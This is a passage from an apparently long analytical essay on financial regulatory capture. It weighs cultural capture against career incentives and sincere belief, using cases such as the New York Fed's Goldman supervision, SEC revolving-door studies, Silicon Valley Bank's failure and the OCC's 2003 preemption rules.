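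That is a serious point against the cultural explanation, but it does not rule out cognitive capture. Golub and colleagues also found that the Fed's policymakers shared the assumptions that investment managers' self-interest would generally prevent dangerous risks from building up and that regulation was burdensome. The banks were telling people something very similar. Officials may have got these ideas from their economics training, from bankers or from both, and they had no reason to explain where the ideas came from at a meeting about interest rates.

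### The belief in finance

In *13 Bankers*, Simon Johnson and James Kwak tried to explain how that assumption became so widespread. The title refers to the heads of thirteen large banks who met President Obama at the White House in March 2009 and left with their jobs and banks largely intact. They argued that Wall Street's influence came from its campaign and lobbying money, its former colleagues in government, and its cultural capital.

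One of the main examples is the defeat of Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In 1998 she proposed asking the public whether privately traded derivatives needed more oversight. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chair, and Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, opposed even asking. Congress blocked her, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

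The episode shows that senior officials of the time found the industry's position respectable and Born's eccentric. Rubin had spent most of his career at Goldman Sachs, while Greenspan had championed free markets since long before he ran the Fed. They could have reached the same view by different routes, and only Rubin's looks much like cultural capture. Born had been a derivatives lawyer, and her familiarity with the industry had not made her trust it.

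Johnson and Kwak had more success showing that investors believed personal ties were valuable. With Daron Acemoglu and two other economists, they studied share prices in November 2008, when news broke that Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, would become Treasury secretary. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2016) found that financial firms with personal connections to Geithner gained about 12 percent more over ten trading days than general market movements would predict. The team thought investors expected that, in an emergency, he would rely on people he already knew. That would be influence through relationships, but showing that it occurred would require separate evidence about Geithner's decisions.

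### Pressure from above in Britain, and awe at the IMF

In Britain, a well-documented alternative to the cultural explanation is that politicians wanted supervisors to be gentle. In 2005 Tony Blair, then prime minister, complained publicly that people saw the Financial Services Authority as a serious hindrance to respectable companies. Turner, who became its chairman in 2008, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that all the pressure on the agency before the crisis had been to be less intrusive.

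A supervisor who went easy on a bank in those years may have done so because she admired the bankers, but she may also have been influenced by what she read in the newspapers. Turner had an interest in spreading the blame, though he had not been at the agency when it made its worst mistakes. The politicians in Downing Street may themselves have been culturally captured by finance, in which case supervisors needed only to follow their instructions.

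The International Monetary Fund (IMF) does not supervise banks, but it reviews its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of danger. Its Independent Evaluation Office investigated why it had given so little warning, and published *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* in 2011. The office blamed groupthink, "intellectual capture", poor analytical methods and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis.

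The evaluators used "intellectual capture" to mean that IMF economists had been too impressed by other officials. The American and British authorities were famous, had more data and employed large teams of excellent economists, and IMF staff felt uncomfortable contradicting them. This is one of the best real examples of Kwak's status mechanism, and it involves no bankers. It also suggests how an outlook could spread well beyond the people who deal with the industry, since the IMF could have absorbed Wall Street's view from the Fed if the Fed had absorbed it first.

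The evaluators called this only "perhaps" a case of intellectual capture. They also reported a more material reason for silence, which was that some staff felt they could go only so far in criticising the governments that own most of the IMF. An economist who kept quiet for that reason might still have seen the risks.

### Inside the New York Fed

The New York Fed supervised several of the country's largest banks. After the crisis, its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong. Dudley gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

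Beim interviewed staff at different levels and delivered his report in August 2009. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully. One interviewee said that within three weeks on the job, they had seen the capture set in.

The Swiss officers in the previous section also favoured their own platoon after about three weeks, so people can plausibly come to identify with a group that quickly. But three weeks is also long enough for a new examiner to learn what the boss wants, and Beim found a good deal of deference to superiors. Staff were afraid to contradict them, and the organisation's habit of seeking consensus watered down the staff's findings. Another interviewee did not want to give an opinion before knowing what the boss thought.

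Beim's report is better evidence than Buiter's paper because Beim asked the people who did the work, and they had little to gain from saying that they had been too soft. But he interviewed them after the crash, when everybody knew that the supervisors had missed something and "capture" had become a fashionable word for it. He also had no stricter agency for comparison. His evidence establishes that people inside the New York Fed saw deference as a real problem, but it is much less clear how much of that deference came from attachment to bankers and how much from a timid hierarchy.

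Carmen Segarra's secret recordings let outsiders hear meetings and conversations from her time at the New York Fed. Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined in October 2011 as part of the New York Fed's effort to hire tougher specialists. The New York Fed assigned her to Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in May 2012, by which time she had recorded about 46 hours. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the radio programme *This American Life* broke the story in September 2014.

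The most revealing recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Banco Santander. Goldman was being paid to hold some Santander shares temporarily, which made Santander look better capitalised to European regulators. Mike Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, told colleagues that the deal was legal but shady, and they prepared to challenge Goldman about it. At the meeting, Silva raised the main issue rather gently, and the matter more or less ended there. Afterwards, one team member worried that they might have been too hard on Goldman and might discourage it from sharing information.

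Silva had a low opinion of the deal, so cognitive capture explains little here. He and his team seem to have lost their nerve in front of people they would have to face again, which fits Kwak's relationship mechanism. It also fits the simpler wish for a quiet life that Ayres and Braithwaite described. The worry about information is a different motive, because an examiner who depends on a bank to volunteer facts has a professional reason to be polite. The deal was apparently legal, so it isn't obvious how much a tougher team could have done.

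Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her finding, and she said they fired her because she refused. The New York Fed said it had fired her solely for her performance, and it rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy.

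When Dudley appeared before the Senate that November, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether the New York Fed should act more like a police officer. He compared its role to that of a fire warden, who makes sure that a building won't burn down. A fire warden needs the occupants' cooperation and isn't trying to catch them breaking rules, so on Dudley's view some of what sounds like deference on the recordings was proper supervision. But Beim had warned the New York Fed about excessive deference more than two years before the recordings were made.

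Together, Beim's interviews and Segarra's recordings are much stronger evidence than Kwak's "I'm one of you" anecdote, which nobody has connected to a decision.

### Emails at the Securities and Exchange Commission

In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, sued Goldman over an investment called ABACUS. Goldman had sold it to investors without telling them that a hedge fund had helped choose the mortgage securities behind it and was betting that those securities would fail. The SEC charged the firm and one fairly junior employee, Fabrice Tourre. Goldman settled for $550 million.

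James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives too, on a broader legal theory. His colleagues and Robert Khuzami, the head of enforcement, opposed him. In 2016 the journalist Jesse Eisinger published some of their internal emails. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) called one of the emails a smoking gun.

Reid Muoio, who led the SEC team that investigated complex mortgage securities, wrote of the people the agency sues as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak read this as sympathy for people Muoio saw as similar to himself. Kidney had a similar worry at the time and warned his colleagues in an email not to adopt the thinking of the people behind these deals and "join the Wall Street Elders". Kwak thought Kidney's colleagues wanted to feel part of a sophisticated club, not necessarily to get jobs on Wall Street.

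The emails are unusual because they record an official's attitude to defendants during a case, so we don't have to infer it from the outcome. But as Kwak noted, the sympathy extended to securities defendants in general. A lawyer who had spent years watching lawsuits upend people's lives might well feel the same about a small-town stockbroker, out of ordinary mercy. To show cultural capture, one would want evidence that the SEC treated bankers more gently than less glamorous people who had done similar things. Kwak compared Goldman's treatment with that of minor drug offenders, but the SEC has no authority over drug cases.

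Kwak also admitted that he could not judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. If it would probably have lost, a lawyer with no feelings about Goldman would have made the same choice. He answered that legal risk was evidently not the only factor. The emails support that, but they don't show that sympathy changed the result.

### Silicon Valley Bank as a later check

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023 after a run by its depositors, many of them technology start-ups. It seemed a likely case of cultural capture because it served a highly prestigious industry and its chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. Becker's board seat looked very bad, although Reserve Bank directors do not take part in supervision.

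Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks later. He found that supervisors had been slow to understand how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and slow to act on the problems they did find. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had planned an enforcement agreement with the bank in 2022 but had not finished the agreement when it collapsed.

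Barr attributed much of this to pressure from the Fed's leadership, which had favoured a lighter style of supervision after a 2018 law relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size. Examiners had no written instructions to be less assertive, but staff told the reviewers that expectations had changed and that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. Like the New York Fed's team at Goldman, supervisors saw many of the problems and hesitated, but they seem to have been deferring to their own bosses.

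Neither Barr nor the Fed's inspector general, who published a separate review that September, blamed supervisors' identification with bankers. This is only moderate evidence against the cultural explanation, because neither set out to measure identification. An examiner is also more likely to tell an official reviewer that her bosses wanted less fuss than that she was a little in awe of the bank. Barr also had reason to stress the change of policy, which his predecessor had led and he wanted to reverse.

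Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that one board member had overseen the whole review, and she called for an independent one. She took over Barr's supervisory role in 2025 and has concluded from SVB that examiners spent too much time on procedure and paperwork and too little on the plain financial risks that caused the bank to fail. That autumn the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Barr, still a governor, warned that the changes would weaken supervision. Barr and Bowman disagree about whether SVB's examiners were too timid or focused on the wrong things, but both explanations concern the instructions and incentives that examiners worked under, and neither depends on examiners having liked the bankers.

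## Whether career incentives explain the same conduct

Examiners respond to their bosses' instructions, but they may also be thinking about their next job. Suppose an examiner expects to spend the second half of her career at a bank, for several times her present pay. She doesn't have to admire bankers or identify with them to see that a reputation for being difficult could keep her from getting that job. So she goes easy on the banks, and she sincerely believes this is good policy, because few people like to think of themselves as selling favours. If career incentives fully explain her leniency, culture adds nothing to the explanation.

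Career incentives can also explain much of the evidence for cultural capture. High-status industries usually pay well. Former colleagues who are still an official's friends can recommend her for jobs, and firms pay the most for people who understand the rules when the rules are complicated. Kwak's conditions for cultural capture therefore also describe a good job market for former regulators. Evidence that officials were sincere does little to rule out career incentives, because an official who wants a job on Wall Street may also believe what she says.

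Career incentives can influence regulators without anyone striking a bargain. Brezis and Cariolle (2019), in *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence*, quote the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who thought that bribes were uncommon because they are illegal and that hopes of a later job with the regulated firms were more pervasive.

### What a ban on industry jobs would reveal

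A hypothetical supervisor believes that a bank deserves a lower rating, but she stays silent because what she would lose by speaking up outweighs her sense of duty. Her silence would look the same to an observer whether she feared losing job prospects, which would be a career incentive, or standing among people she identifies with, which would be cultural capture.

Suppose the government bans supervisors from ever working in the industry. A supervisor who had avoided downgrading a bank to protect her job prospects would then downgrade it, but one who was protecting her standing still would not. The table adds two more cases.

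| Effect of downgrading, apart from the 5 for duty | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 6 in job prospects | −1: silent | +5: downgrades |
| Costs 6 in standing | −1: silent | −1: silent |
| Costs 3 in job prospects and 3 in standing | −1: silent | +2: downgrades |
| Costs 6 in standing but gains 2 in job prospects | +1: downgrades | −1: silent |

In the mixed case, half of the supervisor's reason for staying quiet is cultural, but she still speaks up once she is banned from taking industry jobs. A ban that works therefore shows that job prospects mattered, but it doesn't rule out the influence of culture. In the last case, being strict makes her more employable, so the ban makes her more lenient.

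The example also separates job prospects from standing, but the two are often linked. Banks hire on recommendation, so an official who loses standing among bankers probably loses job offers too. A supervisor who knows she can never become a banker may also gradually stop thinking of herself as a future one.

### When the SEC came under a ban

American law comes close to creating this experiment. For a year after leaving, senior federal employees may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf to influence its decisions, and may not represent or advise foreign entities. These restrictions apply only to people whose base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used the payroll records of 22 million federal employees to find out who was avoiding the restrictions.

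The study found more people than expected earning just below the threshold in 33 agencies. It estimated that about half the staff in these agencies were responding to the rule, each giving up about $6,400 a year to stay under the threshold. Those just below it had generally won more promotions and larger bonuses than their colleagues, but their progress slowed as they approached it. They were also more likely to leave government and then to become lobbyists. Identity and friendship can't easily explain why anyone would avoid a pay rise at exactly that salary, and many of these officials were evidently preserving the option of a job outside government.

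The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2014, so Kalmenovitz and his co-authors compared its enforcement lawyers before and after the change. They studied 609 lawyers whose salaries were within $5,000 of the threshold at some point between 2010 and 2017. Before 2014, lawyers just above the threshold enforced the law about as actively as those just below it. Once the rule restricted the lawyers above the threshold, they became more active relative to the others, as the incentive account predicts. They were more likely to allege fraud and to bring cases that defendants contested instead of settling.

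The lawyers had some choice about which side of the threshold to be on, which weakens the comparison. The share just below it rose from 64 percent before the change to 94 percent afterward. The few who remained above may have been people who never wanted an industry job, and they may always have been more eager to enforce the rules and identified less with opposing lawyers. If so, the difference between the groups reflects who stayed above the threshold more than any change in the lawyers themselves. The comparison controlled for each lawyer's length of service, office and competition for cases, but it had no measure of ambition or outlook.

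The ban was also mild, since it lasted only a year and a former SEC lawyer could still advise clients behind the scenes. Kalmenovitz and colleagues put their results into a model and estimated that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent, while abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent. The effects are small partly because employees can avoid the rule by earning slightly less. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and we can't infer from them how officials would behave if they had no realistic chance of an industry job.

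### Why a firm might want a strict regulator

The incentive account assumes that industry rewards leniency. Economists have also proposed that industry rewards strict enforcement, an idea usually called the "schooling" hypothesis. On this view, officials learn complicated rules in government and show their skill by enforcing them vigorously, and firms then pay for that expertise. A bank in trouble with its regulator may well prefer to hire a strict examiner over a lenient one.

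The best evidence comes from a study of SEC trial lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014; journal version 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. The team measured each lawyer's aggressiveness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

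SEC lawyers who left for private practice generally had enforcement records similar to those of lawyers who stayed, except that they won larger damages in cases that involved any. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in this specialisation was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. We would not expect this pattern if the lawyers had been currying favour with future employers.

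But strict enforcement brings clients to defence firms, so an SEC lawyer can be tough on companies without harming the business of the firm she hopes to join. A bank that hires its own examiner, by contrast, has itself been subject to her strictness. The study also looks at cases only after the SEC has filed civil charges, so it would miss any favour a lawyer did by dropping an investigation earlier. The SEC does not publish data on people it investigates but never charges.

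Some results pointed towards leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington were less likely to have cases with criminal proceedings. Damages were lower when the defendant's law firms employed more former SEC lawyers. The second result is relevant to the cultural account because deHaan and colleagues suggested that these former SEC lawyers might be friends with officials still at the agency. They may also be good at negotiating with the SEC. Neither pattern appeared in the other measures of enforcement.

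Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs to follow people's moves into and out of bank regulation from 1988 to 2013. They found that somewhat more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was severe. They reasoned that fewer would have left at those times if banks gave jobs in return for leniency. Even more people moved the other way, which fits the idea that people join an agency to learn rules that have become valuable to know.

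Lucca and colleagues called their own test "admittedly naïve", and it is rather indirect. Banks facing a wave of penalties need people who understand enforcement, so they would probably hire regulators then whether or not those regulators had been strict. The data show when people moved, but not how any of them had treated a bank.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal, looks more closely at individual decisions. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed rotation, so the economists could compare how the two rated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The economists found no evidence that the revolving door made state examiners more lenient, and attributed more of the gap to the weight state agencies gave to the local economy.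 State regulators who had given harsher ratings were also more likely to leave for the private sector, which again fits the schooling explanation.

This design is better than counting departures because the banks don't choose their examiner in any given year. But it still compares agencies rather than officials with different loyalties. A state examiner who worries about local jobs may be responding to her agency's mission or to her neighbours. Responding to her neighbours would be close to Kwak's relationship mechanism, but the ratings alone can't show which influence is at work.

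Share prices suggest that former regulators benefit the firms that hire them. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to their industry on the day they announced such a hire. They also found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 percent between 2001 and 2015. Investors may have expected better compliance or better access, either of which would have led them to bid up the shares.

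Newer work has not settled the matter. In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) traced the full careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly and managed more complex regulations than those who didn't. This seems to support the schooling explanation, but agencies may give their hardest work to people with outside experience. Kalmenovitz is also an author of the salary threshold paper, whose results point in a different direction.

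These findings are easier to reconcile because they answer different questions. Comparing officials who move with officials who stay shows what sort of person moves. Restricting the job prospects of officials already in post comes closer to showing how those prospects affect them. Talented, energetic officials could attract the most offers and still be slightly less energetic than they would have been without them. The type of job probably matters too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door covers several different practices. A trial lawyer who sells courtroom skill has different reasons to be strict from an official who plans to sell access to her old colleagues.

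Schooling need not be good for the public, either. Brezis and Cariolle describe an official who builds up "bureaucratic capital", meaning inside knowledge of needlessly complicated rules together with connections in the agency. Each extra unit takes more effort to create than the one before. In their model, the amount that maximises her lifetime income is

Ĥ = T(τq)^(1/γ)

where T is the number of years she spends as a regulator, τ is the number of years she later spends in the industry, q is the price the industry pays per unit each year, and γ, which is greater than zero, reflects how quickly further units become harder to create. If γ is 1, doubling the price doubles the capital she creates. If she can't work in the industry at all, τ is zero and she has no reason to create any.

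An official like this could look very strict while writing rules that only her future employer can navigate. Brezis and Cariolle describe the case of Israel, where almost every head of bank supervision over forty years went on to run or chair a financial firm. Former colleagues recalled that these officials often issued "unnecessary directives" and were nice to the people they worked with. This anecdote isn't systematic evidence, but it shows why counting rules or penalties is a poor way to measure devotion to the public.

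### Officials who came from the industry

Researchers have trouble detecting culture by studying where officials go next, because career incentives could also explain why an official favours a future employer. Past jobs are more informative. A bank has already paid its former employee for her work, so if she favours it only because she worked there, she is probably acting on loyalty, friendship or an outlook she learnt there.

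The oldest evidence concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. In 1979 William Gormley studied commissioners who had come from the industry, and in 1986 Jeffrey Cohen studied both arrivals and departures. Later economists disagree about what Gormley showed. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) reports that he found arrivals from broadcasting made decisions in the industry's favour more likely, while Cohen found that a commissioner's industry background was unimportant in explaining votes. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors cite both studies as finding no pro-industry bias.

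Cohen also found that commissioners who later worked in the industry shifted towards supporting it in their final year on the commission. His findings roughly fit the incentive account, since commissioners' next jobs made some difference while their past jobs made little. However, the FCC has only a handful of commissioners at a time, so a few unusual careers could affect the result. deHaan's team looked for a similar effect among SEC lawyers and found little. Lawyers in their last year were less likely to have charged a chief executive, but the difference disappeared when the team compared the same lawyers' earlier and later cases. Only 15 lawyers had cases in both periods, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

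The same team also looked at lawyers who had joined the SEC from private law firms, who made up 141 of the 195 lawyer-case pairings with available data. These lawyers did not get systematically milder or harsher results than the others, even if their old firms often defended clients against the SEC. This is some of the most direct evidence against the cultural account, but it isn't decisive. The sample was small, and a few years at a defence firm may leave a lawyer identifying more with good litigators on either side than with the companies she once represented.

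In a 2013 book on central bankers' careers, the political scientist Christopher Adolph found that those who had worked in private finance tended to deliver lower inflation than those who had risen through government. Lenders generally benefit from low inflation, so the former bankers seem to have kept some of their old profession's views. Adolph attributed the pattern only partly to socialisation. He argued that central bankers also try to impress "shadow principals", his term for the employers they hope to work for next. Former bankers are the most likely to want another job in banking, so a central banker's past career is also evidence of which job she wants next.

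Agencies commonly exclude new recruits from decisions about a former employer for a time. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024), the most telling recent study, examines a looser tie that such rules tend to miss. Some of the SEC staff who check companies' financial statements used to work for one of the big accounting firms, and they sometimes review a company that their old firm audited. The reviewer has never worked for the company, but she might recognise the auditor's habits and know people at the firm.

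*When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, a research summary from the McCombs School of Business, reports that SEC reviewers who used to work for Deloitte or another big audit firm were less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts if their old firm had audited them. The summary stresses that this happened without any financial incentive or continuing relationship, and that the bias faded as reviewers spent more years at the SEC. It attributes this to old professional identities weakening as new norms took hold.

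This is much closer to the comparison the cultural account needs than anything in the record from 2008. If a reviewer were simply careless, or soft on business in general, she would also miss errors in accounts that KPMG had audited. Her apparent leniency was instead toward accounts audited by her old employer.

A reviewer who trained at Deloitte may have learnt the same methods as its auditors and so miss the same errors. This could happen even if she disliked everyone she used to work with. It would still be cognitive capture in a loose sense, but it would have little to do with a sense of belonging.

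A reviewer with no current financial stake in a former employer might still hope to return there. The summary refers to a *New York Times* report about tax lawyers who left big accounting firms for the US Treasury, wrote rules that helped the firms' clients, and then returned to the firms with promotions. If reviewers who hoped to return left within a few years, the remaining staff would look less biased even if nobody had changed their mind. Following the same reviewers over time would help to separate the effect of these departures from a real weakening of identity.

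Selection is a problem for every study of regulators' past employment. People who leave a bank for a regulator, usually for less money, are unlikely to be typical bankers. Some may have left because they disliked what they saw, so former bankers may be stricter regulators than the industry's culture alone would make them. Politicians can also choose commissioners for their views. A president who wants light regulation may appoint a broadcaster to the FCC who votes for it, even if working in broadcasting never changed her opinions. An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to industry jobs before they became regulators, as the Swiss Army assigned officers to platoons, but no agency recruits that way.

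### Beliefs that make self-interest comfortable

The two accounts also overlap within a single person. In a 1982 paper, George Akerlof, who later helped develop the identity model, and William Dickens built an economic model of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with their actions or self-image. In their example, workers in a dangerous trade may persuade themselves that the job is safe because constant fear is unpleasant. They feel better, but they may not buy safety equipment when it becomes available, and some of them get hurt. In the model, people have some choice over their beliefs and weigh the comfort of a belief against what they could lose by acting on it. Once adopted, a belief tends to last.

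This could explain how the official Kwak described comes to help the banks and her own career with a clear conscience. She has even less reason than the workers to resist a comforting belief, because workers who misjudge the danger get injured themselves, while most of the losses from her misjudging a bank fall on depositors and taxpayers.

A regulator who adopts a view that suits her career still needs it to be respectable, and the people around her determine which views are. An article in ProMarket suggests how this might happen with private lawsuits by shareholders. SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, who tend to be hostile to such suits, and rarely deal directly with the lawyers who bring them. Many SEC lawyers also move into defence work. An SEC lawyer could easily come to think that most of these suits are a nuisance, since that opinion would suit her career and she would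 hear it from nearly everyone she talked to.

If this is how it works, the value of 5 for duty in the example isn't fixed. Suppose the supervisor has persuaded herself that downgrading the bank would do slight harm, so the value for duty falls to −1. A ban on industry jobs removes the loss of 6, but she still stays silent because she no longer thinks the bank deserves a downgrade. Her silence began with her career, but an observer might conclude that the cause had always been cultural. The ban should work better on people who join after it takes effect, since they never had the same reason to adopt the belief. At the SEC, the lawyers above the threshold became more active within four years of the change. If the ban changed their behaviour, and not just which lawyers were above the threshold, then any belief they had used to justify leniency was not very hard to give up.

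## Whether regulators sincerely held reasonable beliefs

An official may also hold a belief that suits the banks because she has heard the arguments and thinks they are right. Many economists shared such beliefs before 2008, expecting freer financial markets to put money to better use and make credit cheaper. Voters also elected presidents who favoured lighter regulation and appointed officials who agreed with them. If these officials then loosened the rules, they were doing what voters had asked for. On this view, people who call those decisions "capture" are only disagreeing with them.

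Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She argues that groups that lose a dispute over a rule use the label "capture" differently from groups that win. That is a good reason to distrust the accusation when the losing side makes it, although a group that lost because of capture would complain too.

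The crisis also doesn't prove that the earlier decisions were bad. Suppose a looser rule makes borrowers better off by $10 billion a year but creates a 2 percent chance each year of a crisis costing $300 billion. The expected cost is $6 billion a year, so the rule is good, even though a crisis will probably happen eventually. If the true chance is 4 percent, the expected cost is $12 billion a year and the rule is bad. We can't tell from a single crisis which figure was right. Kwak accepts this in principle, though he is highly sceptical that the crisis was a fluke.

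Some decisions are harder to defend. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, let IndyMac backdate new capital so that the bank looked healthier than it was. A belief in efficient markets does not justify this. The Federal Reserve declined to check whether nonbank mortgage lenders were obeying consumer law, although the 1994 statute on high-cost mortgages covered certain types of loan regardless of who made them.

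Regulators' beliefs may still explain a good deal. James's *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* compares American rules for banks and for asset managers between 2008 and 2018, using speeches, hearings and 17 interviews with officials. It divides regulators into those who thought markets mostly correct themselves and those who thought markets build up hidden dangers. Bank rules were strict while the second group was in charge and loosened from 2017, as new people arrived and views changed. Rules for asset managers were lax at first and became moderately strict from 2015.

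The banks had money and prestige throughout, so those advantages alone can't explain why the rules changed direction. But political pressure also changed in 2017, and officials give speeches partly to justify what they have already decided. James's account is also consistent with industry having influenced regulators' beliefs.

### Testing the OCC's 2003 proposal

In 2003 the OCC tried to override state consumer law, continuing the campaign behind *Smiley*. Critics objected loudly at the time, which makes the decision a good case for Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture.

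The OCC finalized two rules in January 2004. One exempted national banks from whole categories of state law on lending and deposits. The other barred states from using lawsuits to regulate national banks indirectly.

The OCC argued that a single national standard would serve the public interest by keeping credit available. It said that conflicting state laws raised costs, made loans harder to sell to investors and might drive lenders out of some markets. Consumers Union (2003) replied that the proposal would free national banks from nearly all state consumer protection statutes and spread abuses. Researchers could test both accounts by checking whether similar borrowers in the same state ended up with worse loans from national banks or from lenders still under state law.

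In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested another benchmark: what Congress intended in the statute, as upheld by the courts. By that standard the OCC had a mixed record, and its reading of the law was aggressive but not absurd. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that Michigan could not supervise a national bank's mortgage subsidiary. In 2009 it held that the OCC had gone too far in stopping states from suing national banks to enforce valid state laws. Justice Scalia, who had deferred to the agency in *Smiley*, wrote the 2009 opinion. Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state law in 2010.

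The OCC's preemption rules clearly moved policy towards what national banks wanted. *OCC Preemption Rulemaking* (2005), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, analysed 373 comment letters that were not form letters. Kwak notes that opponents were a majority in every category of commenter except one part of the banking industry. All the state attorneys general questioned the OCC's legal analysis.

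However, letters are a poor measure of the public interest. The people who write them are not a random sample, and state officials were defending their own powers as well as consumers. Some critics also feared that the rules would put state-chartered banks at a disadvantage, so the proposal favoured one part of the industry over another. Whether it also moved policy away from the public interest depends on which account of that interest is right, and we can't determine that from the letters.

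The OCC said it was acting because banks had been asking so many important questions about which state laws applied to them. One large bank, National City, had gone further and asked the OCC to declare that Georgia's law against predatory lending did not apply to it. The OCC agreed in the summer of 2003. National City had therefore deliberately sought a result very similar to that of the OCC's own action.

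It is much less clear that the banks caused the rules. The OCC had been fighting state law for years and had its own reasons to continue. It is funded by fees from national banks, and its head, John Hawke, openly promoted freedom from state law as an advantage of a national charter. He might have issued the rules even if no bank had asked. GAO found that the OCC had generally followed the law on rulemaking, but had kept little record of its consultations with the states or of why it considered the rules not "significant", a label that would have brought extra review. The agency also published the final rules while Congress was in recess, although some members had asked it to wait. This suggests that the OCC was determined to issue the rules, but doesn't show why.

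The case for capture is plausible but unproven, and it is weakest on causation. Carpenter and Moss mention the OCC's pre-emption of state mortgage laws when they discuss "corrosive" capture, the kind that weakens regulation. But in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), his chapter of their book, Carpenter also warns that an agency may agree with an industry for innocent reasons, such as when the public and the industry happen to want the same thing.

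The test also poses a problem for the sincere-belief defence because it considers only the industry's intent, not the official's. If banks had deliberately spread a false belief among regulators, and it had changed policy at the public's expense, the regulators would have been captured however sincerely they held it. Sincerity clears an official of dishonesty, but we still need to know how she formed her belief and how she responded when someone gave her reasons to doubt it.

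### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist and a leading finance scholar, gave the Federal Reserve such reasons in August 2005. He presented his paper at the Fed's main policy conference, which that year celebrated Alan Greenspan's long tenure, and argued that modern finance might have made the world riskier. Investment managers earned a lot when returns were high and lost little when they were low. This tempted them to take risks that seldom went wrong but would be disastrous when they did, because until then the returns looked like skill. Managers also had reason to copy one another, because losing money when everyone else did hurt their careers less than losing it alone. Rajan suggested requiring managers to keep some of their pay invested for longer.

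Donald Kohn, a Fed governor and later vice chair, gave the formal reply to Rajan's paper. He thought that private firms had strong reasons to control risk themselves, that new financial products spread risk more widely, and that government regulation could weaken this discipline. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise slightly Luddite. He compared finance to transport, where progress had brought new kinds of accident but had been overwhelmingly good. Alan Blinder defended Rajan, but Kwak says that Fed policy did not change.

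Kohn and Summers offered real arguments, and in 2005 the evidence seemed to support them. Banks had come through the collapse of technology shares and the 2001 recession in good shape, and Rajan himself thought a catastrophe unlikely. But an official who thought Rajan was probably wrong could still have asked supervisors to find out how traders were paid and what risks they were taking. Those inquiries would have cost little compared with the losses Rajan described.

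Rajan's reception is also a problem for the cultural account. He had the right training, great prestige and many acquaintances in the room. If identity, status and relationships decided whom Fed officials believed, they should have been receptive to him. He may have lost standing by attacking the group's shared outlook at an event honoring its hero. But if high status helps an economist persuade officials only when he holds the right opinion, then the opinion mostly explains whom they believe.

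Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would protect their shareholders. An honest person who had made a mistake would say that, but so might someone who had absorbed the bankers' outlook, since many bankers had lost faith in it by then.

### How independent were the economists?

Officials who rejected Rajan's warning could say that most experts agreed with them. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, questions how reliable that agreement was. A finance professor at the University of Chicago, he complains that economists readily explain how incentives corrupt regulators but assume they themselves are immune. Companies offer economists consulting work, board seats and private data. One of his younger colleagues got the chance to study a payday lender because she had already written favourably about such loans. The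 lender had no say over her conclusions, but an embarrassing result would have made it hard for her to get such data again.

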